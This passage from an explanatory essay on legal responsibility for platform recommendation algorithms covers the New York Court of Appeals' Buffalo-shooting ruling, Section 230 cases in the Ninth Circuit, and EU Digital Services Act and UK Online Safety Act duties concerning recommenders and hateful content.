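Moody also left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds solely to users' behaviour. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a federal judge in California has since told Meta, Google and TikTok that the amendment does not protect algorithms that predict what people will find interesting. If higher courts agree, a platform's written rules against hate would have stronger protection than its engagement model. American legislators might then be able to restrict the engagement model, but not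 dictate how the platform filters hate.

### How the Buffalo case ended

New York's Court of Appeals ruled in Patterson on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three. It dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit without deciding whether Section 230 protected these companies. The majority held that the murders were not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed their platforms. This is a test of proximate cause, which limits how far legal responsibility extends along a chain of events. The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, because the families had not specified which features of these platforms were addictive.

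At this stage the judges had to accept the families' factual allegations as true, so they made no finding about whether recommendations radicalised Gendron. They held that the companies would not be liable even if the recommendations had radicalised him. The law can treat an actual cause of a crime as too remote to create liability.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had adequately alleged a wrongful, addictive design. But she knew of no court that had found provocative content the proximate cause of a violent crime, and she worried about how far liability would extend if a correlation between social media use and one user's crime were enough. Goldman (*NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, 2026) notes that the majority limited its conclusion to cases where the platform allegedly harmed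 the attacker rather than the plaintiffs directly. Users who say a platform's design harmed their own mental health can still sue in New York.

A lawyer for one victim's family said they were assessing their options. The claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit would be difficult to appeal to the US Supreme Court because the decision on them rests on state law.

Other courts still apply Section 230 to recommendations. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit on 3 November rejected a claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable users. The decision is not binding precedent. Two Rohingya women have asked the same court to reconsider their suit over Facebook's alleged part in the destruction of their villages in Myanmar, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

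The Ninth Circuit has also made it harder for platforms to end lawsuits early. In August it held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and costly cases before winning. Researchers could benefit, since plaintiffs in a case that continues can demand internal documents, including any experiments a company has run on its recommendations.

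### Recommenders as a risk under European law

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, and the duty does not depend on proof that a recommendation caused a particular attack. The risks include the spread of illegal content, such as illegal hate speech and terrorist propaganda, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public security. Platforms must examine the design of their recommender systems, among other factors.

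Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Its list of possible measures includes removing illegal hate speech faster and testing and adapting recommender systems. A platform can therefore respond with a downstream filter, a change to the model or both. The European Commission can fine a platform that fails to comply up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Legal but hateful posts can contribute to a systemic risk, so a platform may have to limit how widely it recommends them even though it does not have to remove them.

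The companies write the assessments themselves, although independent auditors review their compliance. Amnesty says X's published assessments contain too little detail about its recommender's effects. Outsiders cannot judge whether a measure worked without figures such as the share of recommendations that lead to illegal hate speech, before and after filtering.

The Commission has been investigating X's handling of illegal content since December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about the recommender and ordered X to preserve records of future changes to it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern hateful content. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to all the systemic risks of X's recommender, including those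 of its switch to a system based on Grok.

In February 2026 the Commission came closer to demanding a redesign, though the case concerned addiction rather than hate. It reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and suggested that the company change its recommender and features such as infinite scrolling. As of that month, the Commission had not ordered any platform to add a filter for hateful content or to retrain a recommendation model because of such content.

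Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to limit illegal content, including incitement to racial hatred, but Ofcom cannot use it to punish X for what happened in 2024. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms prepare for surges of illegal content in a crisis, and that they keep posts that show signs of being illegal out of recommendations until moderators have reviewed them. Under the second proposal, a regulator would require a downstream filter. This could have held back a post like Connolly's during review, but only if X's systems had recognised it as potentially illegal. To keep it out of recommendations after that, X would have had to reach a different decision about it.
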